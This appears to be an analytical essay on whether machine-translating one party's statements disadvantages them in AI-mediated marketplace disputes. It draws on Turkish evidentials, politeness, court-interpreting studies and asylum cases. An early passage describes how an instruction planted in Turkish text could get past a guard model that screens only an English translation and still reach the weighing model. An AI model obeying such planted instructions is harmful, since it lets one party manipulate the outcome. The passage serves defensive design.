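Here $A_{\text{en}}$ is the model's accuracy on good English text, $A_{\text{orig}}$ is its accuracy on the same content in the original language, and $T$ is the accuracy lost through translation errors. GPT-6.1's verdicts on exam answers matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time, so $A_{\text{en}}$ and $A_{\text{orig}}$ can differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. If $T$ were larger than that, GPT-6.1 would be less accurate reading the translation than reading the original. Qwen3.8-27B changed about one verdict in seven, so the difference could be as large as 14.3 points, and translation could help it more. X-Guard's average accuracy over 132 languages was about 27 points lower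 than its accuracy in English. If the translator caused most of that loss, translation would help X-Guard only in languages where its safety model got less than about 70% right without it.

Translators tend to be worse in the same languages that models read badly, so knowing that a language is low-resource isn't enough to decide whether to translate. In *Translate, then Detect*, ordinary classifiers gained more from translation in well-resourced languages, where the translations were better. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the text instead, translation helped most in low-resource languages, improving its accuracy in six of seven. This is probably because Llama's reading declined more in those languages than the quality of the translations did.

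In the coat dispute, a platform with a strong multilingual model has little reason to translate the seller's Turkish for accuracy. A platform with a small model trained mainly in English has more reason to translate, especially if the seller writes in Amharic and the platform can find a good Amharic translator. Translation is also easier to justify for summarizing his account than for finding a date or quoting a phrase.

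The guard and the weighing model can read different versions. A platform could screen an English translation and then give the original to a weighing model that reads Turkish well. But if the translator garbled or omitted a planted instruction, the guard would approve the translation without seeing the instruction, and the weighing model would still receive it in the original. MITRE's file-path example has the same weakness. To avoid it, the guard would have to screen the Turkish as well.

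## What translation loses: certainty, politeness and tone

A translation passes a benchmark if the model still picks the right answer, but a party's statement also conveys how sure they are, how they regard the other side and how strongly they feel. A translator can get every date right and still make a cautious seller sound certain, or a polite one sound guilty. Translation can lose facts, certainty and its source, politeness, and emotional force. Much of the evidence on the last three comes from human translators and court interpreters, so it is better at showing what can go wrong than how often current machine translators make these mistakes.

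### Facts

Factual losses include wrong names, wrong amounts, missing negations and confusion over who did what. Turkish negates a verb with a short syllable inside the word, so *teslim edildi* means "was delivered" and *teslim edilmedi* means "was not delivered". Turkish also uses a full stop where English uses a comma in large numbers. If a seller values the coat at 1.250 lira, meaning 1,250, and the translator leaves the digits unchanged, the weighing model may treat the value as 1.25.

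Some facts disappear in translation because only one of the languages has a word for them. *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020), which describes translating English test sentences into Turkish, points out that "boy" and "girl" can both become *çocuk*. Two contradictory sentences, one about a boy running and the other about a girl running, can then turn into the same Turkish sentence. Translation in the other direction can add a fact. A seller might write that the carrier handed the parcel to a *çocuk* at the buyer's door. If the English version says "a boy" instead of the safer "a child", a buyer who has only daughters will think the seller made it up.

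Ten bilingual speakers checked samples of those translated sentences. In more than 90% of individual judgements and more than 95% of majority judgements, they decided that the logical relation between the two sentences had survived. That is a good result for 2020, but small error rates add up over a whole statement. If translation changed 2% of claims, independently of each other, a statement with 20 claims would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one changed claim.

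Even an accurate translation of "yes" can mislead when it answers a negative question. Hale, in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, recounts an exchange in an Australian court, where a lawyer put it to an Aboriginal witness that an old man "didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness answered yes, and the interpreter had to explain that this meant the old man had not gone. Other languages treat negative questions in the same way, so an AI mediator that interviews the parties by chat could record the opposite of what a party meant.

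### Certainty and where it comes from

Turkish verbs can mark how the speaker knows about a past event, which linguists call *evidentiality*. *Paket teslim edildi* states as fact that the parcel was delivered, typically because the speaker saw it happen or has direct evidence. *Paket teslim edilmiş* presents the delivery as something the speaker heard about or inferred. The seller was in Izmir when the coat reached Dublin, so he might well use *edilmiş* to pass on what the carrier told him.

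English verbs have no such ending, and "The parcel was delivered" is a fluent translation of both sentences. If the translator uses it for *edilmiş*, the translation presents hearsay as a direct assertion. If the carrier's record then turned out to be wrong about the date, the text given to the weighing model would show the seller stating something false, although he had only repeated what he was told.

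The choice of ending also depends on how far the speaker trusts the source, not only on whether the knowledge is direct or indirect. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Every source was second-hand, so a textbook rule would predict the indirect ending throughout. Among answers with one of the two endings, speakers chose the indirect one 32% of the time after an official source and 48% of the time after an informal one.

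Writing "reportedly" for every *-miş* would not fix the problem. A seller who trusts the carrier's tracking system may write *edildi* about a delivery he never saw. Official notices often use a longer form, *teslim edilmiştir*, which contains *-miş* but formally states a fact. *From Fables to Newspapers* (Simeonova and Arslan, 2025) found that patterns in Turkish and Bulgarian evidentials varied across seven kinds of writing, including news and police reports, but it did not cover complaints to a marketplace.

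Human translators lose this information too. In *Lost in translation, apparently*, Tosun and Filipović (2022) found that Turkish–English bilinguals translated first-hand information more correctly than second-hand or inferred information in both directions. Summarizing the same experiment in *Türkçe Dil Bilgisel Kanıtsalların Kurgusal Anlatıda Kullanımı ve İngilizceye Çevirisi*, Üzüm, Demir and Polat (2023) note that bilinguals living in Britain and America usually did not show in the English that information was indirect, and that those who had learned English early marked it least often.

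Üzüm and colleagues compared Orhan Pamuk's novel *My Name Is Red* with its published English translation to see whether a professional translator would do better. The English often dropped the original's indirectness and the uncertainty that came with it. In one passage, a character infers from stories he has heard what people in another country use dreams for. The translation says dreams "could be manipulated", which replaces an inference with a possibility. Elsewhere, though, the translator added phrases such as "I have heard tell". A literary translator has stylistic reasons to leave out a word like "apparently", so a plain business message may lose less in translation than the novel did.

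Choosing a different pivot language might not help. Kozera-Sławomirska's *Эвиденциальность в турецко-русском сопоставительном освещении* compared another Pamuk novel with its Russian translation and found that the translation neutralized the Turkish evidentials or only partly made up for them.

English can express the distinction in separate words. In *Source vs. Stance*, Tosun and Vaid (2018) gave Turkish and English readers sentences in their own language with various evidential and modal wordings. Both groups could use the wording to judge where the information came from and how likely the event was to have happened. A translation that omits "apparently" may therefore change both how likely the event seems and where the information seems to come from.

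Üzüm and colleagues suggest "apparently" or "evidently" for inferences, and "reportedly", "supposedly" or "allegedly" for hearsay. In a dispute, "allegedly" would hurt the seller, because English readers tend to hear suspicion in it, and he would seem to doubt his own carrier. "The carrier tells me that the parcel was delivered" would be better if the rest of his statement shows that the carrier was his source. If it doesn't, the translator has to guess the source or leave it vague.

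The same problem arises in reverse when the platform translates its English proposal into Turkish, because the verb in "Customs held the parcel" has to take one ending or the other. Karakaş and Şimşek gave ten language models 200 sentences like those they had shown to native speakers. This table gives the share of indirect endings among the usable answers from the native speakers and two of the models.

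| Who completed the sentence | After an official source | After an informal source |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 32% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to use the past tense | 2% | 16% |
| Orbita v0.1 | 33% | 19% |

Gemma moved in the same direction as people but used the indirect ending far less often. Orbita moved in the opposite direction. A model from the Turkish marketplace Trendyol gave no usable answers with either prompt. These are fairly small open models, and filling in a blank is a different task from translating. Still, a translator with Gemma's preference for the direct ending would tend to present the carrier's account to the seller as an established finding.

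### Politeness and relationship

Turkish has two words for "you". People use *sen* with friends and children, and *siz* with strangers and customers. If the seller addressed the buyer as *siz* in his first three messages and as *sen* in the fourth, a Turkish reader would notice that he had become contemptuous or, less likely, friendly. In English, both words become "you". A respectful *hanımefendi* could become "madam", which can sound stiff or even sarcastic in an English complaint.

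Conventional apologies are more dangerous, because a decision-maker can mistake them for evidence of fault. *Gecikme için kusura bakmayın* is an everyday way of saying "Sorry about the delay". Literally, it asks the listener not to look at the fault. A close translation might read "Please forgive my fault in the delay", and the seller would appear to admit fault when his case is that customs held the parcel. Leaving the phrase out would avoid the false admission but would make him seem indifferent to a customer who waited twenty-four days for a coat.

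Translating polite words literally doesn't reliably preserve how polite the speaker is. Hale notes that Spanish speakers seldom say "please", use *señor* and *señora* mostly to get attention, and can make direct requests without being rude. A literal English translation could therefore make a courteous Spanish speaker sound abrupt. In one of her earlier studies, interpreters tended to make Spanish testimony more formal in English and English questions less formal in Spanish. People who knew only one of the languages didn't notice the changes.

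### Emotion and force

Hale's review includes an exchange, first published by Mason and Stewart, in which an Italian-speaking father uses his daughter as an interpreter. After receiving an offer, he tells her to call the other man an idiot. She says, "My father won't accept your offer." Her version keeps his decision but removes his anger. The father noticed and told her off, but a seller who reads no English could not notice such a change.

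Translation can weaken a question in the same way. "You posted it late, didn't you?" is an accusation, while "Did you post it late?" is a request for information. In a study of 1,957 questions in Australian courts, Hale found that 13 Spanish–English interpreters left out endings such as "didn't you?" 52% of the time. Rigney studied 964 questions handled by one interpreter in the O.J. Simpson trial and found an error of content or a change of force in 40% of the Spanish versions.

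These interpreters had to work aloud and at speed, unlike a translator of written statements. But their results show why a marketplace should compare machine translation with what people actually achieve. Nobody will hire an interpreter for a dispute over one coat. Not every omission is an error, either. Hale argues that some English tag questions express sarcastic suspicion, and that any Spanish tag would turn them into sincere questions. The accurate Spanish version drops the tag and starts with the equivalent of "so". A word-by-word comparison of the two texts would mark this as a mistake.

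A small omission can affect both facts and manner. In the same trial, a lawyer asked a witness, Rosa Lopez, whether it was true that she had not made an airline reservation. She replied in Spanish, "No, but I am going to do it as soon as I leave here." The interpreter omitted the "no". Lopez had conceded the point and explained herself, but in English she seemed to dodge the question, and the lawyer started to press her again.

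### What mock jurors made of the interpreter's style

The courtroom research measured whether such changes affect what people think of a witness. It builds on work by O'Barr and colleagues on testimony in one language. They found that mock jurors rated witnesses as less credible, competent and intelligent when the testimony contained many hedges, hesitations, fillers and polite forms, even when the content was the same. They called this way of speaking the "powerless" style.

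Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, extended the question to interpreters. In earlier research, she had recorded 18 interpreters over 114 hours of American court proceedings. She closely examined the testimony of 27 witnesses and found that interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations and polite forms of address. When one witness answered in Spanish, "It's a small house," the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house."

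In the politeness experiment, she presented the same Spanish testimony to mock jurors with two English interpretations, one that kept the witness's polite expressions and one that left them out. Over the whole sample, the polite version made the witness seem more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. Jurors who understood Spanish heard the witness's polite words in both cases, yet they rated him as more competent and intelligent with the polite interpretation. Hale suspects that they were rating the interpreter, since they could hear what the interpreter had left out.

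A similar experiment with hedges had the opposite result. Jurors thought significantly less of the witness when the interpreter kept the hedges, although Spanish-speaking jurors showed no significant difference. If the same applied to the coat dispute, the seller would be more believable if the translator dropped "as far as I know", at least until someone proved him wrong, and a faithful translation would put him at a disadvantage for being careful.

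Hale doubted that single features explain much, and tested them together. She first compared 1,379 answers from 17 Australian court cases with their English interpretations. The interpreters had added hesitations and grammatical errors but removed hedges, fillers and repetitions. Some consistently made witnesses sound more powerful and others less so. She then took testimony from four witnesses and prepared four versions of it:

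- the original Spanish, which Spanish speakers rated
- the English that the court interpreter had actually produced
- a polished English version without any of the powerless features
- an unpolished English version that reproduced the witness's own style as closely as possible

English speakers rated the three English versions. The polished one scored significantly higher than all the others for credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four court interpreters improved their witness's ratings compared with the Spanish original, especially for credibility. The fourth, who added hesitations and bad grammar, lowered them. The unpolished version scored almost the same as the Spanish.

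That last result is the most encouraging for translation in general, because it suggests that a version faithful to both content and style can leave much the same impression as the original. But it comes from four witnesses and one pair of languages, and it compares ratings by two groups of people, who may use the rating scale differently. Hale calls for larger samples and other languages.

Later experiments suggest that accuracy alone may not preserve how a witness comes across. *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* (2022) played mock interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old to 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers. Half of the participants heard the interview through an interpreter. The translation was verbatim, but it still changed how they perceived the young witnesses, the interviewer and the interview as a whole. In *Interpreting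 accent in the courtroom*, participants rated a witness more favourably when the interpreter had a foreign accent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier research on witnesses' own accents. Written translation at least removes the interpreter's accent and presence.

All of these experiments used speech and human listeners. It is not known whether a model weighing written submissions would react to hedges and courtesies as people do, but this would be easy to test. A team could copy Hale's design by giving a model the buyer's statement and one of three English versions of the seller's (polished, faithful or curt), then counting how often the proposed settlement changes between versions. If it never changed, much of the worry about politeness would be unfounded.

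### Why a fluent translation hides its mistakes

Readers can see that a clumsy translation may be wrong. In "Parcel from customs was being kept they say", the stray "they say" even preserves the hearsay. Modern machine translation is rarely this clumsy. It produces English that is likely to follow from the preceding text, so an ambiguous Turkish sentence comes out as one smooth reading. Someone who reads "The parcel was delivered" can't tell that the Turkish was less definite.

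Language models are poor even at recognizing that a machine translated a text. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, showed passages to three large models without the source text and asked whether a person or a machine had translated them. The table shows results for translations into English, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of passages that the model called machine-made, first for human translations and then for machine translations.

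| Model | EU legislation | Medical text | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 26 / 23 | 10 / 16 | 17 / 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 / 16 | 14 / 17 | 20 / 21 |
| GPT-5 | 26 / 20 | 12 / 15 | 20 / 14 |

If a model has any skill at this task, the second number in its cell should be much higher than the first. In four of the nine cells it was lower, meaning that human translations were labeled as machine translations more often than actual machine translations were. Yemanberhan and colleagues say the models recognize human text reliably, but a model that always answered "human" would also be right about every human translation. On English text, these three models did little better than guessing. They did much better in Spanish, where they correctly identified 56% to 60% of machine translations and mislabeled 12% to 21% of human ones.

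The conversational passages came from Amharic, Swahili and Afrikaans, all low-resource languages, yet the models classified at least 70% of the English machine translations as human work. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt didn't improve detection overall. With those examples, and across all target languages combined, the models flagged about 45% of the translations that scored lowest on an automatic measure, but only 15% to 17% of those that scored highest.

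Smaller models that the team trained for the task did better, particularly when they were given several sentences at once. But they missed more translations when these came from a system not included in their training. Machine translations evidently leave traces, but a general model is unlikely to detect them just by reading the text.

The experiment tested whether machine translations could be recognized, which is different from finding errors. How natural a translation looks doesn't show whether it is accurate. A marketplace can tell the weighing model which statements it has translated, but the model would still need the Turkish text to find out which "apparently" had been dropped. Telling it might even do harm, if the model responded by doubting everything the seller wrote.

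### When losing tone might be fair

There is a reasonable case for letting translation remove tone. Whether a buyer gets a refund shouldn't depend on her charm or the seller's bluntness. In O'Barr's research, most witnesses who spoke in the powerful style were professionals, and most who spoke in the powerless style were working-class. A decision-maker who trusts the powerful style more is therefore partly rewarding social class. If translation turned every statement into the same plain English, it would remove that unfair influence.

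This argument is right in some disputes. If the platform's rules grant a refund for late delivery, whatever the cause, the buyer's irritation and the seller's courtesy don't affect the result.

A translation should preserve how certain a party is. "As far as I know, customs held it" is a weaker claim than "Customs held it", and the platform needs to know which was made to decide whether to ask the carrier for proof. Omitting the qualification removes evidence without making the decision more impartial. Translating an apology as an admission is also a mistake, because it changes what the seller conceded.

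The interpreter studies found that translation mostly replaces one tone with another, which contradicts the argument's further assumption that it removes tone. Hale's interpreters cut some features of powerless speech and added others, and which way the testimony shifted depended on the interpreter. Machine translators may well be more consistent, but each will have its own tendencies, and readers always find English prose warm or cold, confident or hesitant, to some degree. A platform that wanted neutral statements would have to rewrite them deliberately, including the buyer's, which is already in English and would otherwise keep all its original feeling.

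Mediation is a harder test for the argument, because a mediator has to find terms that both people will accept, and those terms depend on how firmly each person holds their position. The seller might write *İsterseniz küçük bir indirim yapabilirim*, "If you like, I can give a small discount", which sounds like an opening offer, or *En fazla küçük bir indirim yaparım*, "A small discount is the most I'll give", which sounds like a final one. If the translator renders both as "I offer a small discount", the translation omits what the model needs to decide whether to ask for more. Adri, the AI mediator, could waste several proposals on a seller who had already named his limit.

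Translation can also hide how much regret a party feels. *Kusura bakmayın* may be no more than good manners, whereas *size karşı mahcup oldum* expresses real embarrassment towards the other person. A mediator who reads "I apologize" in both cases may miss that the second seller would probably agree to a larger refund, or that the buyer might settle for a smaller one if she knew how he felt. Anger matters too. The Italian father's refusal calls for a different next step from a polite one, because someone who has just called the other side an idiot is unlikely to accept a slightly better figure an hour later.

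Human mediators soften what the parties say about each other, and Adri removes hostile wording from offers. But the party sees Adri's changes before he sends the offer, whereas a translator changes the tone without telling him, and both the mediator and the opponent get the altered version. The buyer in Dublin may be better off without the seller's insults, but the translation used to settle the case needs to include them. A platform could give the model a translation that keeps the seller's anger, and send the buyer a milder version once the seller has approved it in Turkish.

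## Whether parties who write in their own language are disadvantaged

A translator can drop a hedge, or make an apology sound like a confession, without changing who wins, so whether a seller in Izmir is worse off for writing in Turkish depends on what "worse off" means.

A party is at a *disadvantage* if, on average over many disputes, it gets worse outcomes than an opponent with an equally good case because of the language it wrote in. A single mistranslation can make one seller lose, but people who write in Turkish are at a disadvantage as a group only if such mistakes hurt them more than they help them. Losses with other causes don't count. For example, a marketplace may side with buyers in every close case, which hurts sellers whatever language they write in.

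People also complain of unequal error, unequal control and unequal burden, and any of these can exist without a disadvantage in this sense.

*Unequal error* means that one party's text contains more translation mistakes. The buyer's English statement contains none because it isn't translated, while the number in the other party's text depends heavily on the language. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for American courts, cites a study of hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into six languages. Accuracy was 94% in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 83% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. The study dates from 2021 and tested translation out of English, so its figures are a poor guide to how accurately a current system translates into English. The large gap between languages is still a good reason to test each one separately.

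Translation errors that help a party as often as they hurt it cancel out on average, but they can still change who wins. Suppose a seller's case is 0.3 points stronger than the buyer's, and translation raises or lowers the seller's score by 0.5 points with equal probability. The seller will win half the time instead of always. A seller whose case is 0.3 points weaker will also win half the time, instead of never. If both kinds of seller are equally common, sellers as a group win as often as they would without the errors, but some wins shift from sellers with stronger cases to sellers with weaker ones.

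*Unequal control* means that the model reads only one party's own words. The buyer can revise her English statement, with a chatbot's help if she wants, and know that the model will read exactly the version she approved. The seller can word his Turkish statement just as carefully, but he has no say over the English translation. He lacks that control even if the translation has no mistakes and he wins.

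*Unequal burden* covers cost, delay and the work of checking. In American small claims courts, which handle disputes about as modest as the one over the coat, this burden can fall on one side because only a party who doesn't speak English needs to find an interpreter. *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from Language Access Advocates to the state's judicial council, reports that Orange County's court, on its small claims page, makes each person responsible for finding an interpreter and suggests asking a friend or relative.

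### Two equal cases on a five-point scale

The following numbers are invented. The weighing model scores each statement from 1 to 5, and both parties' cases deserve 3.4. The model adds 0.45 points to anything written in Turkish. Translation into English removes that bonus, and the meaning lost in translation lowers the seller's score by another 0.20.

| What the model reads from the seller | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Seller's lead |
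|---|---|---|---|
| The Turkish original | 3.85 | 3.40 | +0.45 |
| The English translation | 3.20 | 3.40 | −0.20 |

Translation cuts the gap by more than half and hands the lead to the buyer. If $b$ is the language effect and $t$ is the translation loss, the seller's lead is $b$ when the model reads the original and $-t$ when it reads the translation. The gap narrows only if

$$t < |b|$$

and whenever $b$ and $t$ are both positive, it changes direction. The seller's own score falls by $b + t$, or 0.65 points, so he could reasonably feel that translation had cost him the case, while the buyer could reply that he should never have had the bonus.

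The bonus in this example is larger than the average Turkish bonus from any of Zhou and colleagues' four prompted judges. With the smallest of those averages, 0.15, the same translation loss would turn the seller's lead into a larger deficit of 0.20. With the one judge that scored Turkish below English, the seller would be about as far behind after translation as before.

A smaller gap reduces wrong results in the many disputes where one case is better, even though any lead decides the winner when the cases are equal. Suppose the true difference between the parties is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 points in the buyer's favour to 2 points in the seller's. Without translation, a tilt of 0.45 towards the seller wrongly gives him every dispute in which the buyer's true lead is smaller than that, or about 11% of all disputes. With translation, a tilt of 0.20 towards the buyer gives her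 5% that she should lose. Under this assumption, translation more than halves the number of wrong results, although all the remaining ones go against the seller.

### Whether models mark translated text down

The illustration assumes that translation lowers a statement's score. Nobody has measured this on dispute statements, and the closest experiments suggest that translation may often lower the score only slightly, or even raise it.

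In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), researchers had Gemma 3 27B rate chatbot answers on a five-point scale, once in the original language and once in English translation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of ratings, which is zero when the distributions are identical, was consistently low for languages with a large or moderate amount of training text. The ratings differed slightly more for Zulu, which the researchers attribute to information possibly lost in translation.

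If a whole set of ratings had dropped by 0.65 points, as the seller's score does in the example, the two distributions would probably have looked quite different. But individual answers can swap scores without changing the distribution, and a party cares only about his own score. The rubric also did not measure how convincing a claim is.

Models may even favour translated text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) tested models on pairs of Swedish sentences, one translated by a person and one by a machine. ("Translationese" means the unnatural wording that translation tends to leave behind.) The models mostly assigned a higher probability to the machine's version, sometimes even when its wording was obviously odd. The best result against one set of machine translations came from the largest Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, which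 favoured the human sentence 58% of the time. However, a model can assign a sentence a higher probability without finding its author more persuasive.

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test that is closer to judging. The judge chooses between a good reference answer and a version that NLLB has translated into another language and back. The two differ in length by no more than 5%, and the researchers keep only verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. In one condition both answers are correct, so any preference reflects style. In the other, the researchers add a small factual or logical error to the back-translated answer to see whether the judge puts correctness before style. A marketplace would also want to test the reverse, with the error in the natural English answer and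 the awkward translation correct, because an honest seller whose submission was translated may face a mistaken buyer who wrote in English.

### Writing in English as a second language

The seller's third choice is to write his statement in English himself. The model would then read the words he chose, but he could say only what his English allows. He might leave out the part about customs because he can't explain it, or write "customs kept it" because he doesn't know how to add that this is only what he heard. His writing would also show that English isn't his first language.

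Most evidence on how models treat such writing comes from essay marking. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 27B further trained on 480 essays with human marks. The model scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. At least two trained raters had marked every essay, but the public data show only whether the result was low, medium or high. The model chose the same band as the raters for 78% of essays.

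Within each band assigned by the raters, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The model moved 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of the European languages into a higher band, but only 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages. The mix of languages in the 480 training essays doesn't explain this, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number (56 and 52) and their scores shifted in opposite directions.

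Gayed offers two explanations and can't choose between them. The model may react to writing habits that the marking scheme ignores, which would be bias. Or the bands may be too broad, so that German speakers in the high band write better on average than Japanese speakers in the same band. The published figures somewhat support the second explanation. The table shows the model's average shift within bands, in standard deviations, and the share of each group's essays that the human raters put in the high band.

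| First language | Essays in the high band | Model's shift within bands |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

Across all 11 languages, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.96. A group that writes better overall probably also writes better within each band, so the model may only be responding to differences within the bands. But a bias against weaker writers would produce the same pattern, so the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

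Turkish speakers' results were almost exactly neutral compared with those of other foreign writers whose English the raters placed in the same band. This doesn't show how the seller would fare against his opponent, who is a native speaker. An essay marker should give less fluent English a lower mark because the test measures fluency, but a weighing model that did the same would penalize the seller for something that has no bearing on when he posted a coat. The study shows that a model can be trained to detect differences in fluency, but not whether a model would ignore them when asked about a refund.

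A model might also treat writers differently if it infers that they are not native speakers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that scoring errors for non-native English writers increased when the model correctly identified them as non-native. The increase was significant in two sets of essays, but a third set showed a significant decrease.

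A seller with little English would probably write in Turkish, run the text through a free translation app, and file the result as his own. The platform would then have no Turkish original to check, and he would be unable to tell what he had signed. The California letter describes a harsher case, in which a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence asked a self-help office in Yuba County for help with a restraining order. The staff gave her the forms in English and told her to fill them in with Google Translate.

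In the illustration, the seller does better writing in English if he loses fewer points to his weak English than the 0.20 he would lose to the platform's translator. Nobody has measured the loss from weak English in a dispute. It surely varies more from person to person than translation quality does, so writing in English may be better for a seller who studied in London but worse for one who knows less English.

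### Asylum claims

The best-known reports of harm from machine translation come from asylum cases in the United States. Boing Boing's *AI translation puts asylum seekers in jeopardy* (2023) quotes the news site Rest of World's account of a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan, whose claim a court denied because her written application didn't match the story she had told in her first interviews. AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* attributes the mismatch to a translation tool that allegedly swapped pronouns in her written statement, and attributes the decision to an agency rather than a court.

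In a second case, a translation tool translated a word in a Spanish speaker's account as her "boss", and her application failed, according to Futurism, citing The Guardian. The same article notes that Google Translate did not recognize Dari at the time. The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) describes lawyers who missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse. Their translation app kept breaking down, and they ran out of time.

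No one knows how often this happens. One translator told his organization, Respond Crisis Translation, that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The Star repeats the figure, but it is one man's estimate about his own caseload, and people probably called him in after something had gone wrong. Most of the reports rely on the same organization, which also objects in its own statement, *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, that the technology puts translators out of work. The reports date from 2023 and concern older tools. None compares the machine's mistakes with those a human translator would have made for the same applicants, many of whom could not have afforded one. The Rest of World reporter told PBS that the backlog of asylum applications was 1.6 million in December 2022 and that agencies present the technology as a way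 to get through them faster.

The cases do show how a small mistake can decide a claim. The person deciding compares two accounts by the same applicant and treats any difference as a sign of lying, so a slip that would mean nothing in a single document becomes evidence about her honesty. This could easily happen on a marketplace that lets the parties write several times. In Turkish, *verdim* means "I gave" and *verdik* means "we gave", a difference of one letter. If the seller writes *verdim* twice and the second is translated as "we gave it to the carrier", the weighing model may conclude that he has changed his story. The buyer's messages aren't translated, so translation can't introduce a contradiction between them.

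Errors by human interpreters can be just as harmful. Fair Trials' *Interpretation and Translation Directive* (2026) describes a couple from French-speaking Africa who were convicted at a 2019 trial in Ireland over the genital mutilation of their daughter. They said she had fallen on a toy. The Court of Appeal set the convictions aside in 2021 after finding serious inaccuracies in the interpreting. Lawyers told Fair Trials that the interpreter still works for the state.

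### What courts and arbitrators have to do

The Court of Justice of the European Union has used French as a pivot language for decades. According to its *Multilingualism Policy*, a case can begin in any of the 24 official EU languages. Usually the applicant's language, or that of the national court asking for guidance, becomes the "language of the case", and the parties must use it. The Court then translates their pleadings into French, the language in which the judges deliberate and draft the judgment. The authentic version of the judgment is the one in the language of the case, and it prevails if the two differ.

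In a case in Portuguese, both sides plead in Portuguese and the Court translates both sides' pleadings into French, so any loss in translation, and any leniency or strictness towards Portuguese, affects both equally. In the coat dispute, which follows a similar procedure, only the seller's submissions are translated for the model. The Court also employs lawyer-linguists, who have a legal qualification and know at least three EU languages well, and its language staff make up more than a third of its employees. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Linguistic policy of this site* states that the Court's website offers automatic translation for news items because there is no time for a person to translate them.

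These rules protect a party's ability to bring a case and read the judgment in a language they understand. They bind the Court and anyone who appears before it. A defendant who did not choose the language must still plead in it, so even these rules leave some of the burden on one party.

In arbitration, the parties can choose the language themselves. Under Article 22 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a text that states can adopt as their own law, the arbitrators decide if the parties can't agree, and they may require a translation of any document submitted as evidence. This makes the language of the proceedings predictable, but it gives no party a right to use his own. Article 18 offers more protection to a party whose submissions are translated, because it requires arbitrators to treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present his case.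 Under Article 34, a court can set an award aside if a party proves that he was unable to present his case. A very bad translation might meet that test, but the party normally has to apply within three months of receiving the award, so he would need to discover the problem before then.

The Model Law is binding only in states that have enacted it. Hong Kong has enacted Article 22, and Lexmea's *Hong Kong Arbitration Ordinance* page reproduces its text. A marketplace's complaints desk is usually not an arbitral tribunal, so a seller who lost there could not rely on these articles.

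Criminal law gives the strongest protection. Under Directive 2010/64/EU, a suspect who doesn't understand the language of the proceedings has a right to an interpreter and to written translations of the essential documents. The translation must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, the suspect can complain if it isn't, and the state pays whatever the verdict. The European Parliament's *Judicial cooperation in criminal matters* (2010) notes that Denmark is not bound by the directive. Because the directive protects people whose liberty is at stake, it places no duty on anyone in a dispute over, for example, a coat that arrived late.

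A right to complain about poor interpretation is not enough to protect parties. Fair Trials consulted lawyers in 13 countries and reports quality problems in all of them. Lawyers said it is hard to prove that an interpreter performed badly, and in France the court's notes are only summaries, so there is often no full record to check the interpretation against. A platform that works in writing has an advantage because it can keep both the original submission and its translation.

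The law doesn't recognize a general right to choose one's language. EULITA's *Case-law of the European Court of Human Rights on language assistance*, compiled by an association of legal interpreters and translators, includes a decision that witnesses have no right to speak a language of their choice. In another case, a Dutch court disregarded a letter in Spanish because nobody had translated it, and the human rights court found no breach of the writer's right of appeal. Language assistance is for people who can't understand the court's language or make themselves understood in it. Somebody with passable English may therefore have to write in English without any help.

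### Rules on machine translation

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin in any programme that receives federal money, including the state courts. Spulak takes this to mean that courts must give people with limited English the same information as everyone else, and recommends never using machine translation for hearings or to convey legal information, except to produce drafts for a professional translator to correct. This advice is not binding, but a federal regulation requires the health programmes it covers to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation on which a person's rights depend.

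Ohio has the strictest rule. Since 13 November 2025, it has prohibited courts from using AI for substantive legal translation or for interpreting in legal proceedings, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules*. Courts may still use AI for signs and other non-legal text if they disclose it. The rule protects litigants from AI errors, but they may wait longer for a human translator or interpreter. Slator's *Ohio Supreme Court Proposes Rules on AI Translation* reports that the state doesn't have enough interpreters for the roughly 100 languages it needs, and that the court may revise the rule as the technology improves.

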